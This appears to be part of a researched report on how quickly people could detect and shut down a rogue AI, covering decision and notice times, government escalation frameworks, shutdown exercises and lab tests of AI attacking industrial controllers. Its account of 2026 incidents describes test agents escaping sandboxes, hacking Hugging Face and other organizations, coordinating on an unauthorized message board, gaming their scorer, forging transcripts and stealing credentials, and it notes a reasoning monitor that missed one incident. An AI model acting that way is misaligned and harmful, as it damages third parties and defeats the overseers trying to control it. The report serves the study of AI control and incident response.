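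Other products and proposals would make it easier to decide on a shutdown. The software company MuleSoft, part of Salesforce, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can stop a single request, one agent or a whole company account by blocking the credentials that agents need. Staff would probably hesitate less to stop one agent than an entire service. MuleSoft claims that the stop order works even if the agent tries to evade it.

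In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a research group in Washington, proposed AI chips that would work only with valid authorization. If the authorization had to be renewed regularly, an AI running on the chips would stop when the authorization expired, even if officials were still deciding whether to shut it down. Versions of the technology exist, but the group says they would need better protection against sophisticated attempts to bypass them.

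### Plans for a government response

If the AI company refused to act, or the AI had spread beyond the company's machines, a government would have to decide whether to order a shutdown. Somani and colleagues found that governments and companies have no common framework for analyzing or responding to such an incident, and that companies' safety frameworks differ on when to escalate. They recommend clear escalation procedures and regular training exercises for AI developers. They also suggest that governments consider making incident reporting mandatory, so that officials learn of an emergency before the company has failed to contain it.

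Gruetzemacher divides emergency measures into three classes by how much they disrupt:

- Class 0 measures affect no more than about one data center. They include closer monitoring and isolating the AI, and the developer can often take them without help.
- Class 1 measures include shutting down computing clusters or whole cloud regions, disrupting networks and disabling robots.
- Class 2 measures shut down power and industrial production over a wide area, which would probably affect billions of people by interrupting medical care, food and water.

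He gives no times for these decisions, but his framework implies that D grows with the class, because each higher class needs approval from a higher level. Leaders following it would therefore take longest to decide in the most dangerous cases. A Class 2 shutdown requires the highest political authorization and very strong evidence, which he concedes may not be available quickly.

Gruetzemacher accepts this because a mistaken Class 2 shutdown could itself be a catastrophe, and because a rogue AI would adapt to a fixed automatic response. He suggests two exceptions. Operators might have standing instructions to shut down if they cannot reach the people in charge, and automatic shutdowns with very high thresholds might be justified if the AI had already weakened people's ability to respond. An AI that knew about the standing instructions could try to keep communications working while preventing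 officials from reaching a decision.

He also expects few incidents to require shutting down only two or three data centers, because he thinks an AI that has spread past a single site will probably be in many. If he is right, D could jump from the half hour that a company allows itself to however long a government needs. He describes a short period after an AI escapes when it still depends on computers that people can identify, because it has not yet set up copies elsewhere. A government that starts deliberating then may not decide before the period ends.

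*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), another RAND paper, examines three options a government could use against an AI that has already spread around the world. The first is to set off a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy from a nuclear explosion that damages electronics. The second is to shut down the global internet. The third is to release specialized AI tools that would attack the rogue AI or compete with it for computing resources.

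Vermeer chose options that one government could in principle carry out alone and at short notice. This would avoid the delay of negotiating with other countries, but a leader is unlikely to order a nuclear explosion over other countries' power grids as readily as a supervisor stops a pipeline. It is also uncertain how quickly the less destructive options could be carried out. Gruetzemacher notes that Vermeer considers a complete internet shutdown particularly difficult, and that the specialized AI tools are still hypothetical.

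### What happened in the exercises

The RAND exercises on a cyberattack by rogue AI agents suggest that a government would lose time working out what to shut down and how. The players wanted to disconnect vulnerable infrastructure before the attackers reached it, but did not know which systems were most at risk or how best to take them offline. In all four exercises they questioned whether the United States could carry out a large coordinated shutdown. Smith and colleagues report that the players wanted a plan for finding and shutting down compromised systems and believed the government had not prepared one.

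The players would also have depended on private companies, because the owners of the affected networks would have had much of the information about what the AI was doing, and the government would have needed cooperation from the companies that make and run the equipment. Some players also wanted to know more about the economic damage from a shutdown and how the public might react. Officials could reasonably ask all these questions in a real emergency, and getting each answer would add to D.

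But the players also said that fear of another attack, and uncertainty about what might come next, would make them favor more aggressive measures, even disruptive ones. A government may decide faster after people have died than when it has only a technical warning, but by then the AI has already carried out at least one attack.

The exercises can't show how long a real decision would take. Each lasted two hours, required no preparation, and gave players options the organizers had written in advance. The players made recommendations to an imaginary president and never had to issue an order or hear a company object to it.

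In another exercise, held in Washington and based on the scenario *AI 2027*, the players got an unmistakable warning that an AI had gone rogue. One participant later wrote that they shut it down internationally and unplugged all the servers, but still lost. Locking everything down took them a few months of game time, and by then a copy of the AI was hiding on a few computers.

By the participant's account, the players did order a shutdown, and those months were spent completing it. The delay is therefore mainly evidence about E and about what happens when an AI has copies at unknown sites, although it is sometimes taken as a reason for pessimism about how quickly people would decide. The evidence is also weak, because the time passed in a game and the players had no real computers to search.

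### Who can lawfully give the order

The owner of a data center can usually switch off its machines, as Colonial stopped its own pipeline. An AI company that rents machines can stop its own software. The hosting company's right to cut off a customer depends largely on their contract. If either company is willing to act, the government may not need to order a shutdown.

A grid operator can order utilities to cut off customers when the grid is in danger. ERCOT used this authority in 2021, and the newer Texas rules on disconnecting data centers also deal with shortages and threats to the grid. A rogue AI running quietly in a data center causes neither, so a grid operator would probably need a different legal basis to disconnect it. If the AI attacked the grid, the operator would have a much stronger case for using its existing authority.

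The federal government had little part in the decision to stop the Colonial pipeline. The company called the FBI within hours, but a supervisor had already made the decision by then. At the Senate hearing, Senator Rob Portman said that CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, could step in only when an affected organization asked for help. Blount said the company also understood that whether to pay the ransom was its own decision, although the FBI discourages such payments.

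Gruetzemacher recommends giving national regulators the authority to order emergency shutdowns of AI systems across industries. He considers preparing to escalate against a rogue AI politically difficult, because it requires authorization at the national security level. If a government has not settled regulators' authority beforehand, a company could challenge a shutdown order, and officials would have to establish its legal basis during the emergency.

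The table gives decision times for each of these parties. Only the ones for facility and grid operators come from real emergencies.

| Who decides | What they can order | Decision time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company | A pause in its AI's activity | Up to 30 minutes after an alert | OpenAI's rule for its own staff |
| Facility operator | A shutdown of its own equipment | Under an hour | Colonial Pipeline, 2021 |
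| Grid operator | Cuts to customers' power in a grid emergency | Probably minutes | Texas, 2021 |
| National government | A shutdown of several companies' sites, if it has the legal power | Unknown | Exercises in which players found no plan |

### The cost of a false alarm

People take longer to order a shutdown if a mistaken one would do serious harm. Colonial's pipeline was closed for five days, and panic buying emptied many filling stations. Blount told senators that people had filled garbage bags with gasoline. He says the shutdown helped stop the malware from spreading, but nobody can know whether the malware would have reached the pipeline's controls without it. In Texas, more than 4.5 million people lost power, some for as long as four days, according to American City & County's *Federal report highlights Texas grid failures*.

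Gruetzemacher proposes that people take an emergency measure only when the damage from the incident is about as large as the damage the measure would cause. He doesn't say how to allow for the chance that the alarm is false. A simple way is to order the shutdown if

*p* × *L* > *C*

where *p* is the probability that the danger is real, *L* is the loss that the shutdown would prevent, and *C* is its cost. Suppose that pausing an AI costs $1 million and that a real incident would cost $1 billion. The pause is then worthwhile if the chance of a real incident is more than one in a thousand, so staff need hardly any evidence. If the only available measure is to cut off a region's power at a cost of $500 million, the chance must be more than one in two. Investigators may need days to become that confident.

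If *L* is the survival of humanity, the same rule could justify enormous damage even at a small probability, and officials might act on weak evidence. Gruetzemacher's demand for very strong evidence protects against this but lengthens D. His framework doesn't resolve the conflict between the risks of acting too soon and too late.

Companies can shorten D by making a shutdown less disruptive. The owner of an AI training run can stop it on slight suspicion because it can be restarted from the last save. A model that hospitals and banks use all day is harder to stop, but its owner could make this easier by arranging a substitute in advance and practicing the switch.

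Staff also need to expect support if they order a shutdown and turn out to be wrong. Portman called Colonial's decision to disconnect its systems an appropriate response, and FERC staff concluded that the Texas operators had been right to cut the power. Both emergencies were clearly real. An engineer can't be sure of the same support after shutting down a profitable AI service over a false alarm, and so may take longer to decide.

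## How long intruders and misbehaving AI agents go unnoticed

People can't start deciding whether to shut down an AI until someone notices a reason to. Notice time (N) is hard to measure because it starts with an event that no defender saw, which investigators have to date afterwards from logs. The most direct evidence for AI comes from 2026, when several companies admitted that their models had broken into real computer systems during testing. The record of human intruders in industrial networks goes back further but has more gaps.

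### The AI incidents of 2026

AI companies test how well their models can hack by giving them break-in exercises with some of the usual safeguards switched off. The exercises are supposed to run in an environment with no internet access. In the cases below, the agents escaped that environment or went beyond its limits, and attacked real systems.

The dates come mainly from OpenAI's technical report on its incident, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). "First notice" means someone saw suspicious activity, and "source identified" means someone knew whose AI was responsible.

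| What the agents did | When (2026) | First notice | Source identified | Containment | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | By 13 July, by Hugging Face | 20 July | Hugging Face cut off access by 13 July; OpenAI began stopping test runs on 19 July | 16 July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI |
| OpenAI agents took over part of OpenAI's own research network | 19 July | 19 July, 12:03 UTC | 19 July | From 17:37 UTC the same day | By 26 August |
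| Three Claude models broke into three organizations | From April | 23 July, by Anthropic | 24 July | All cyber evaluations stopped on 23 July, after the runs had ended | 30 July |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems | January | August, by Anthropic | August | The run had ended months earlier | 9 September |

There have been other incidents. In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta both said that their models had hacked real systems in testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Google also had an incident in May. In June an AI agent reached Australia's Medicare portal without authorization, which came to light only about two months later, in August.

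### What Hugging Face noticed

Hugging Face noticed the July attack on its systems faster than the company whose agents carried it out. At 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July, the agents extracted confidential data from a Hugging Face machine. They ran their first command on one of its machines that afternoon, and in under 13 hours they had administrator-level access across several groups of servers.

noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, which summarizes the victim's own reconstruction, puts the last of about 17,600 actions at 14:14 on Monday 13 July, after the security team had cut off network access. Hugging Face therefore noticed within about 58 hours of losing the first data. Fortune (2026) dates the start of the attack to 9 July, because the reconstruction also counts the two days in which the agents were escaping from OpenAI's test environment and looking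 for a way in.

Hugging Face could have shortened those 58 hours. Several of its security tools produced signals during the attack, but nobody raised their priority or put them together in time. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend caused some of the delay.

Hugging Face could tell that an AI was attacking it but not whose AI it was, and wrote in its notice of 16 July that the model was still unknown. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer, to ask whether the intruder had taken any of OpenAI's data. The two companies realised that the attacker was OpenAI's on 20 July, when OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files its agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials, and had come across the name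 of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

The attack's source was therefore not identified until a week after the attack ended. Hugging Face could lock the agents out without knowing whose they were, but it would have needed to know that to have them shut down.

Reconstructing the attack also depended on AI. Hugging Face used language models to read the logs, and says this took hours instead of the usual days. The safety filters on the commercial models it tried first blocked its requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the company switched to a model it could run on its own computers. The agents had also disguised some of their traffic, and according to noze, a simple search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the stolen secrets. A victim without a suitable model ready might have taken longer to understand what it had found.

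### What OpenAI noticed earlier

OpenAI had several chances to act before July. On 12 May an agent that lacked a file left a note for other agents on an internal server that distributes software packages. Other agents found the server and began using it as a message board. Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using the board and also saw cases of forbidden internet access.

On 26 June agents took administrator control of the server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and the responders worked out that agents in a hacking evaluation were using the server as a message board and as a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to be stopped.

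The agents' activity then caused the server to fail late on 4 July. This time the responders found the takeover, took the server offline and canceled the agents' credentials. The leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board or see why it mattered. Hacking evaluations resumed on 7 July, and within a day agents were back on the internet. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a response sooner.

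The length of N depends on which of these moments counts. Taken literally, N ended on 27 June, the day after the agents took over the server, when the staff on call considered stopping the evaluation. Most of the following three weeks would then be decision time (D), but almost nobody was deciding anything in that period, so it is more natural to say that the company had seen the activity but had not understood it. Either way, a detection tool that works within a day gives no protection if its users treat the alert as a nuisance. If the staff had stopped the evaluation in June and found the cause, the attack on Hugging Face might not have happened.

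The alert that finally led to a shutdown came at 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July and concerned a separate break-in, into OpenAI's own research network. Responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37, five and a half hours later. Meanwhile, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, and took control of the machine running their test environment. They solved their assigned exercise at 17:34, three minutes before the shutdown began. OpenAI later introduced a 30-minute rule for alerts. If the rule had been in place and staff had followed it, they would have stopped these runs before the agents read the secrets.

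Agents in one of the runs that day regained administrator access with material that earlier agents had left on the server, so no agent had to stay hidden between the two attacks. Agents that leave keys and notes in shared storage can pass access to later agents that did not exist at the time of the first break-in.

Finding everything that had to be stopped took longer still. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work with the model family mainly responsible had been shut down. Six days later, OpenAI found one more version running, with little traffic, and shut that down too. OpenAI was searching its own machines for its own models, and there was no sign that the models were evading it.

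### Anthropic's search of its old tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to start searching the records of 141,006 of its own test runs on 23 July. By the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April, that had gone unnoticed for up to three months. The test machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside company that built the exercises. Neither company knew about the connection, and neither had reviewed the records thoroughly enough to find out.

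Anthropic's search also missed a fourth incident, from January. The company came across it in August, in a batch of records the search had overlooked, while collecting records for outside investigators. The incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months, the longest notice time in the table. Infosecurity Magazine dates the disclosure to 9 September.

Anthropic reached two of the three affected organizations in the July report, and neither had detected anything, although in one incident the model copied user data in bulk and deleted records. In another, a model uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, a public library of Python code. PyPI's automatic checks removed the package after about an hour, by which time it had run on 15 systems, but nobody traced it to Claude until Anthropic's own review.

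Each of these runs took 10 to 34 hours of active work. Somebody would have had to notice a run within hours to interrupt it, and a review every few months could only find attacks that were already over.

Anthropic has since tested its newer monitors on the incidents. The company says the monitors that watch a model live and can block its actions catch the behavior reliably. Another kind, which reads the model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the PyPI incident because it relied on the model's repeated claim that it was in a simulation. Anthropic built the monitors and tested them on known cases, so the successes deserve less weight than the failure. Any plan to detect a rogue AI by reading its reasoning risks the same failure, because the reasoning misled the monitor even though Anthropic found no attempt to evade oversight.

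### Whether the agents were hiding

For the most part, the agents were not trying to hide from security staff. Anthropic says that Claude never tried to conceal evidence of its actions, but the situation at OpenAI is more complicated.

METR, which independently evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the unauthorized board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many of the agents had been given impossible exercises and aimed to trick the program that scored them. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring worked.

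The agents wrongly thought that the scorer would read their transcripts to check for cheating, so they researched ways to forge or delete the transcripts. In roughly 7 percent of the transcripts that METR evaluated, an agent made one command look like another, always on a small scale. The agents did this to deceive the scorer, but investigators rely on the same transcripts. An AI could use the same skills to deceive its developer's security team.

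A rogue AI that wanted time would probably also avoid overloading a server or recruiting hundreds of agents for a weekend. An AI that is deliberately hiding would therefore likely go unnoticed for longer than the table shows. But both companies have since improved their monitoring, so the same careless behavior should be noticed sooner next time.

METR's investigation did not cover how OpenAI detected the agents or responded to them. Unlike the account of what the agents did, the dates when the companies noticed them are still supported only by the companies' own statements.

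### Intruders in industrial networks

Industrial companies report faster detection in surveys. In SANS's 2025 survey of industrial security, about one in five respondents reported an incident in the previous year, and they detected nearly half of those incidents within 24 hours. If N were usually a day, almost every attack described so far would have failed, including the 11-day attack on the Polish heat plant.

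But the survey counts incidents of every kind, including ransomware. Ransomware attackers reveal themselves when they demand payment, as they did at Colonial Pipeline. A respondent who finds a ransom note can truthfully report same-day detection even if the intruder had been in the network for a week. Detection times measured from a visible effect therefore don't show how long an intruder who wants to stay hidden can go unnoticed.

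Dragos describes much weaker detection in its review of 2025. Help Net Security's *OT teams are losing the time advantage against industrial threat actors* reports that 30 percent of the cases Dragos responded to began when operating staff noticed something odd, without a security alert. Often nobody had collected the data needed to tell whether an intruder was responsible. Dragos estimates that fewer than 10 percent of the world's OT networks are monitored.

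In May 2025, intruders broke into a US utility through a system for managing mobile devices and used stolen logins to move further into its network. Responders could not establish whether the intruders had moved toward the control systems, because there were too few records from the neighboring networks. If they did, that part of the intrusion may never be detected.

Some preparation is visible from outside. Between March and July 2025, Dragos observed the group Kamacite scanning internet-exposed industrial devices in the United States. The order of the scans, from operators' screens to motor drives, meters and remote gateways, suggested that the group was mapping whole control loops. Dragos found no evidence that the group had broken into any of the devices. Defenders can tell from such scanning that somebody is interested, but not which site is the target, and much harmless scanning looks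 similar.

### Volt Typhoon

Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government says works for the Chinese state, has gone unnoticed for longer than any other known intruder. In February 2024, CISA and its partner agencies reported that the group had kept access to the office networks of some American infrastructure operators for at least five years. They concluded that it was positioning itself to move into the control systems and disrupt them in a crisis. The group mostly used stolen accounts and the administrative tools already on its victims' computers, so there was little malware for a scanner to find.

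One victim was a small public electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts. The intruders were in its network for more than 300 days in 2023, and the utility only learned of the intrusion from the FBI that November. In its case study, Dragos reports that the group had been looking for operating procedures and data on the grid's layout, which would help it tailor an attack.

Three hundred days is longer than any known preparation time (P) for the grid attacks in Ukraine and Poland, except at the larger Polish heat plant if the same intruders were there throughout 2025. Five years is longer than the known history of Stuxnet. These cases show that N can be long enough to prepare an attack, but not that Volt Typhoon had one ready, because nobody has reported that it caused a physical effect.

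The Littleton case also shows that someone other than the victim may end N by discovering the intruder. The FBI was tracking the group across many victims and could recognize it in a network whose owner had noticed nothing unusual. A rogue AI that broke into several utilities would run the same risk, since one careful victim could expose it at all of them.

Attackers may not need long stays if another group breaks in for them. Dragos describes a group called Sylvanite that specializes in breaking in and then hands its access to other groups. One of these is Voltzite, Dragos's name for a group that overlaps with Volt Typhoon. Sivesind (2026), in *OT/ICS Report*, writes that this division of labor cuts the time from break-in to physical impact from weeks to days, but describes this as a trend and gives no measured cases. If this is right, an owner who takes a month to notice an intruder would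 be too late to stop even an attack that nobody had prepared far in advance.

### How the records distort N

These records leave out the intrusions that nobody has found. The quietest intruders are almost certainly the most likely to be missing, which would make the average time unnoticed in known cases too low. Owners who don't monitor their networks can hardly report what happened in them.

Recent cases also bias the average toward short detection times. The AI incidents all took place in 2026, so as of early October none of them could have gone unnoticed for more than about nine months. If an AI broke into a utility in February and nobody finds out until 2028, the case will raise the average then, but it can't be counted today. Investigators learned that Volt Typhoon had gone unnoticed for five years only because they could look back that far.

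Much of the evidence also comes from companies that sell detection. Dragos sells monitoring for industrial networks, so it has a commercial interest in the finding that fewer than one in ten of these networks are monitored. Its incident response cases come from organizations that called for help, which may be worse defended than most, or more alert. The one-in-ten figure is an estimate, but it is plausible because the attacks in Poland and Ukraine also met little monitoring.

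The incentive is less obvious for AI companies. Admitting to an incident invites criticism and perhaps regulation, which gives a company a reason not to search its records. Anthropic started its search only after a competitor's disclosure. When it later widened the search to 481 million transcripts, it found no further cases as serious as the first four, which is decent evidence that there were none in those records. No comparable figure exists for the industry as a whole.

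### Warning signs of lost control

Staff would notice a rogue AI sooner if they had agreed beforehand what to look for. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, a paper from the Institute for Security and Technology, adapt a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. They propose seven indicators:

- scheming, or covertly pursuing a goal while appearing to obey;
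- manipulating users or operators, or coordinating with other AI systems to get around human control;
- deceiving people, by false statements or by leaving things out;
- acting to avoid shutdown, correction or replacement;
- acquiring resources without permission, such as access rights or outside help;
- competently pursuing the wrong goal in situations that differ from training;
- drifting away from intended behavior over time.

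An AI preparing to interfere with a data center's power supply would have to show at least the fifth sign, because it would need access to control systems that it has no legitimate reason to use. But none of the seven signs is rare. According to the paper, researchers have already documented all of them, in experiments or in real use. When a sign appears regularly without disaster, people soon stop being alarmed by it. That is roughly what happened at OpenAI in June.

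The paper also defines warning levels from 0 to 5. At Level 1, the signs have appeared only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in deployed systems, and Level 3 covers several incidents that follow a consistent pattern. Level 4 requires widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. At Level 5, control has failed and corrective measures no longer work.

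The Hugging Face attack fits this scale badly. It began in a controlled test, which suggests Level 1, but the agents coordinated without permission, stole credentials, forged some of their records and harmed another company, which are closer to Level 4. The scale is based on the assumption that tests are safer than deployed products. In the 2026 incidents, the tests were more dangerous because the companies had turned off safeguards that they apply to released models.

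The levels describe AI systems in general more than any particular system. A government might rehearse a shutdown after a rise from 2 to 3, but the rise wouldn't identify which machines to disconnect. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also expect a gradual loss of control, which would leave time to move up the levels one by one. But the agents at Hugging Face went from a single command to control of several server groups overnight.

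OpenAI is drawing up narrower triggers for its own staff, including attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorized coordination between agents, and breaking through another company's security. Such triggers are easier to apply because a person on call can check whether an agent has contacted other agents without judging whether it is scheming. The note left on the server on 12 May would have met the trigger for unauthorized coordination two months before the attack.

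Such triggers would also produce many false alarms. In Anthropic's wider search, a first pass for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2 percent of the total, and the only serious incidents among them were the four it already knew about. There were too many transcripts for people to read, so Anthropic had Claude review them. A company may therefore have to rely on another AI, possibly a copy of the same model, to notice a rogue one.

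## Laboratory tests of AI models on industrial networks

The AI agents in the 2026 incidents broke into ordinary computers. An AI trying to stop people from disconnecting it would have to attack breakers, pumps and their controllers in a similar way. Between the summer of 2025 and October 2026, five organizations tested how well AI models could do parts of that work. The models did well, and some were far faster than people. However, none of the tests involved a bespoke attack, one built for the equipment and process of a particular site.

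### Crossing the network to the controllers

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced AI models on simulated networks called cyber ranges. One of them, "Cooling Tower", focuses on operational technology. Another, "The Last Ones", imitates a corporate network that takes 32 steps to take over, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. In both, the model starts inside the network, nobody defends the network, and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms.

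AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes an April 2026 test of a new Anthropic model. Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the corporate network, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts, but it couldn't complete Cooling Tower. It got stuck in the office part of that range, so the test didn't show how well it would have handled the industrial part.

A month later, a newer version of the same model completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and the corporate range in 6 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Ten attempts are too few to pin down a success rate, and the 95 percent confidence interval for 3 out of 10 is about 7 to 65 percent. The seven failures also matter, because a rogue AI at a real utility might not get a second attempt.

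AISI reports how often the model succeeded but not how many hours it took, so Cooling Tower provides little evidence about preparation time (P). AISI also limited each attempt to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) and expects models would do better with more. A rogue AI with free use of a data center might not have such a limit.

Booz Allen Hamilton, an American government contractor, did publish a time. On 6 October 2026 it released preliminary results from an isolated laboratory in Chantilly, Virginia, that imitates a factory. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* describes hundreds of office and industrial devices, including real controllers, a SCADA platform, a motor drive and a robotic arm, arranged in layered zones like those of a working plant. Booz Allen used two advanced models and declined to name them,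 according to InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026).

The operators told the models where the networks began and ended and gave them general directions, but no source code, engineering documents or advice on industrial equipment. The models met all eight objectives. In one run, a model was acting inside the control zone just over 16 minutes after breaching the outer defenses. In another test, the models found the robotic arm and moved it within minutes. A person had to approve every physical action and, according to InfoCom, every attempt to exploit a flaw.

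The 16 minutes come from a single run, so they aren't an average. They cover only the time until the model began to act inside the control zone. An attacker would need more time to make the equipment do what they want and keep doing it.

Of the eight tests, the one most relevant to disconnecting a rogue AI involved the operators' screens. A model altered a screen, saw that nothing had changed in the control room, worked out that it had edited the wrong version, and then took over the right one. It also found a gateway with open connections to 14 industrial devices, including every programmable controller it had identified. The model noted that it could send those controllers real commands while making "the operator screens lie". Stuxnet did both at Natanz. But Eurasia Review's *The Factory Is Still Running*, an opinion piece, points out that the model only inferred that it could do this.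 Nobody tested whether false readings would have deceived an operator.

A model also found a protective relay, flagged it as critical for safety, and worked out a possible way to take control of it. This is worrying, though it falls short of disabling the relay.

Ordinary obstacles held the models up, though they often found another route. Firewalls and security software slowed them or flagged their activity, and one controller at first rejected a stop command. In one run, a motor would not start remotely because someone had set it to local control. A similar setting on a data center's breakers would keep out an AI that sent commands over the network, but it would also block the utility's own remote command to open them, so someone would have to go there to open them.

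The models relied mostly on the devices' own commands and on default passwords, as the attackers in Poland did. The test therefore shows what AI can do in a plant with weak passwords. Nobody knows how much longer the models would have needed in a well-run plant.

### Taking over one controller

In 2026 the security company Forescout tested whether AI could help an attacker run new code on an industrial controller. This is harder than sending the controller ordinary commands, but it gives the attacker far more freedom, because ordinary commands can do only what the controller's designers allowed. Forescout's researchers already had a working attack on one model of controller, based on a known flaw. They asked Claude to adapt it to a similar model from the same manufacturer, and gave Claude the original attack, the second controller's built-in software and a real device to practice on.

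Crashing the controller was easier and much faster than taking control of it, which fits Assante and Lee's view that disruption takes much less work than designed manipulation. While trying to take control, Claude followed false leads, and several sessions reached the limit of what the model could hold in memory. The researchers switched from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to the more capable Opus 4.6, told it to ask for help when it was unsure, and showed it where the flaw was in the code. The final stage took 8 hours and 32 minutes, spread over several days, and cost $535.74. Once Claude could run harmless code on the device, it took 12 minutes to produce two versions that sent messages over the network.

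The researchers then asked Claude to extend the attack so that they could keep sending the controller commands from outside. One of its attempts permanently ruined the device. Forescout concedes that, without AI, the same researcher might have adapted the attack faster, more cheaply and without ruining the controller.

An attacker who wants to command a controller fails by ruining it, but a ruined controller could suit a rogue AI that only needs a breaker to stay closed, as the ruined RTUs in Poland showed. But an AI that ruins a controller by accident might just as easily stop the pumps that cool its own chips.

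TechRadar's *AI is getting closer to being able to exploit OT* says that $500 would not deter a government. It would matter even less to an AI running on its developer's machines. The expert is harder to replace, because a rogue AI might have nobody to tell it that it was looking in the wrong part of the code. Without a spare controller, it would also have to practice on the one it was attacking. Anthropic has released more capable models since Opus 4.6. They would probably need less help, but Forescout's experiment can't show how much less.

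### Copying a known attack and planning a new one

An attacker can copy a known method instead of inventing one. An experiment at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, gives some idea of how much AI speeds up the copying.

Defenders often learn about a new attack from a written report and have to rebuild it to check whether their defenses would stop it. PNNL built an AI agent called ALOHA to help them do this. PNNL's *Generative AI Speeds up Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) explains that a person describes the attack in plain English, and the agent reconstructs the steps and runs them in an offline environment. The researchers tried this with an attack of more than 100 steps on a detailed model of a water treatment plant, and it took three hours. PNNL estimates that the same job would normally take several weeks and can cost tens of thousands of dollars.

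If "several weeks" means three 40-hour weeks, the agent was 40 times faster. However, the weeks are an estimate, and PNNL did not time a human team on the same attack. The agent also had a head start because the researchers had written some of its tools in advance, according to Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure*. When one of these tools failed, the model detected the failure and used another known method to bypass the same Windows security feature.

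The test used Claude Sonnet 4 in the summer of 2025, so newer models could presumably do more. But the agent followed a description of an attack that somebody had already designed. To write such a description for a bespoke attack, the attacker has to find out how the plant works and decide what to do to it. ALOHA's developers say it can adapt attacks to particular hardware and software, which is closer to what a bespoke attack needs. IT Brew's *ALOHA tool uses GenAI to emulate adversaries* (2026) notes that the tool could help hackers as well as defenders.

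The security company Frenos tested only the planning of attacks. It gave ten models information about an industrial target, a starting point inside the network, a set of possible actions and a goal, and asked them to put the actions in an order that would reach the goal. The study included 16,980 tests, 2,520 of them attempts at a complete plan, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*.

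The 90 percent in that headline applies to three of the ten models. Key4biz's *L’AI pronta ad elaborare piani di attacco a reti elettriche e idriche* lists their scores as 92.9, 91.9 and 89.5 percent. Three other leading commercial models scored between 17.9 and 31.9 percent. The best of the open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, scored 36.2 percent. Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders cannot tell whether the three best were also the newest.

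Frenos also distinguished between finding a route at least once and finding it reliably. An AI with time to spare could draft many plans and keep the best, but it might not be able to tell which was best, because the models tested sometimes left out essential steps or relied on access they didn't have. Such errors show up immediately in a simulation, but an AI planning against a real substation might discover them only during the attack.

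The models in the Frenos study started with information that real attackers have to search for, as Volt Typhoon did at Littleton. A model that turns that information into a plan in minutes would not have shortened the search.

| Test | What the model had | Result | Time people would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's Cooling Tower | Access to a small, undefended network | Completed in 3 of 10 attempts | About 20 hours for AISI's corporate range |
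| PNNL's water plant | A description of a known attack, ready-made tools, human guidance | Attack rebuilt in three hours | Several weeks, by PNNL's estimate |
| Booz Allen's factory | Network boundaries and general directions | All eight objectives met; control zone reached in 16 minutes in one run | Days, for several specialists |
| Forescout's controller | An attack on a similar device, a real controller, expert help | Control gained, then the device ruined | Possibly less than with AI |
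| Frenos's planning study | Target data, initial access, possible actions, a goal | About 90 percent of plans worked for the best three models | Not reported |

These results shouldn't be applied directly to Stuxnet or Triton, which took years. As the last column shows, people would have needed hours, days or weeks for the tasks in these tests. Doing a few days' work in 16 minutes doesn't show that a model can do three years' work in a week, because the longer job may involve different things, such as waiting for access or testing on a copy of the plant.

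### Six minutes against 45

*Reimagining Cyber for a Faster Fight* (Medairy and Turner, 2026), an article in Booz Allen's magazine, describes research in which an autonomous AI attacker took six minutes to gain full control of a network's domain (the system that manages its accounts and computers). Booz Allen also timed a traditional security team, which took 45 minutes to get from the first alert to the incident commander's approval of a response.

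By then the attacker had long been in control, and the team had only obtained permission to act. A 30-minute limit like OpenAI's would also have been too long. The delay came mostly from people passing a decision up the chain of command, so Medairy and Turner recommend approving responses in advance. Software could quarantine suspicious files without human approval and block stolen passwords once one person confirmed. Staff would still make the riskiest decisions, but would follow a script prepared for specific triggers. Colonial's "stop work authority" worked similarly.

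The comparison is less bad for a data center than it looks, because the AI took over an office network, which does not by itself let an attacker open or close a breaker. If the attacker still needed days to get from there to the power equipment, a 45-minute response would be quick enough. Medairy and Turner describe the comparison in only two sentences, so outsiders can't judge how typical the network or the security team was.

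### What the testers sell

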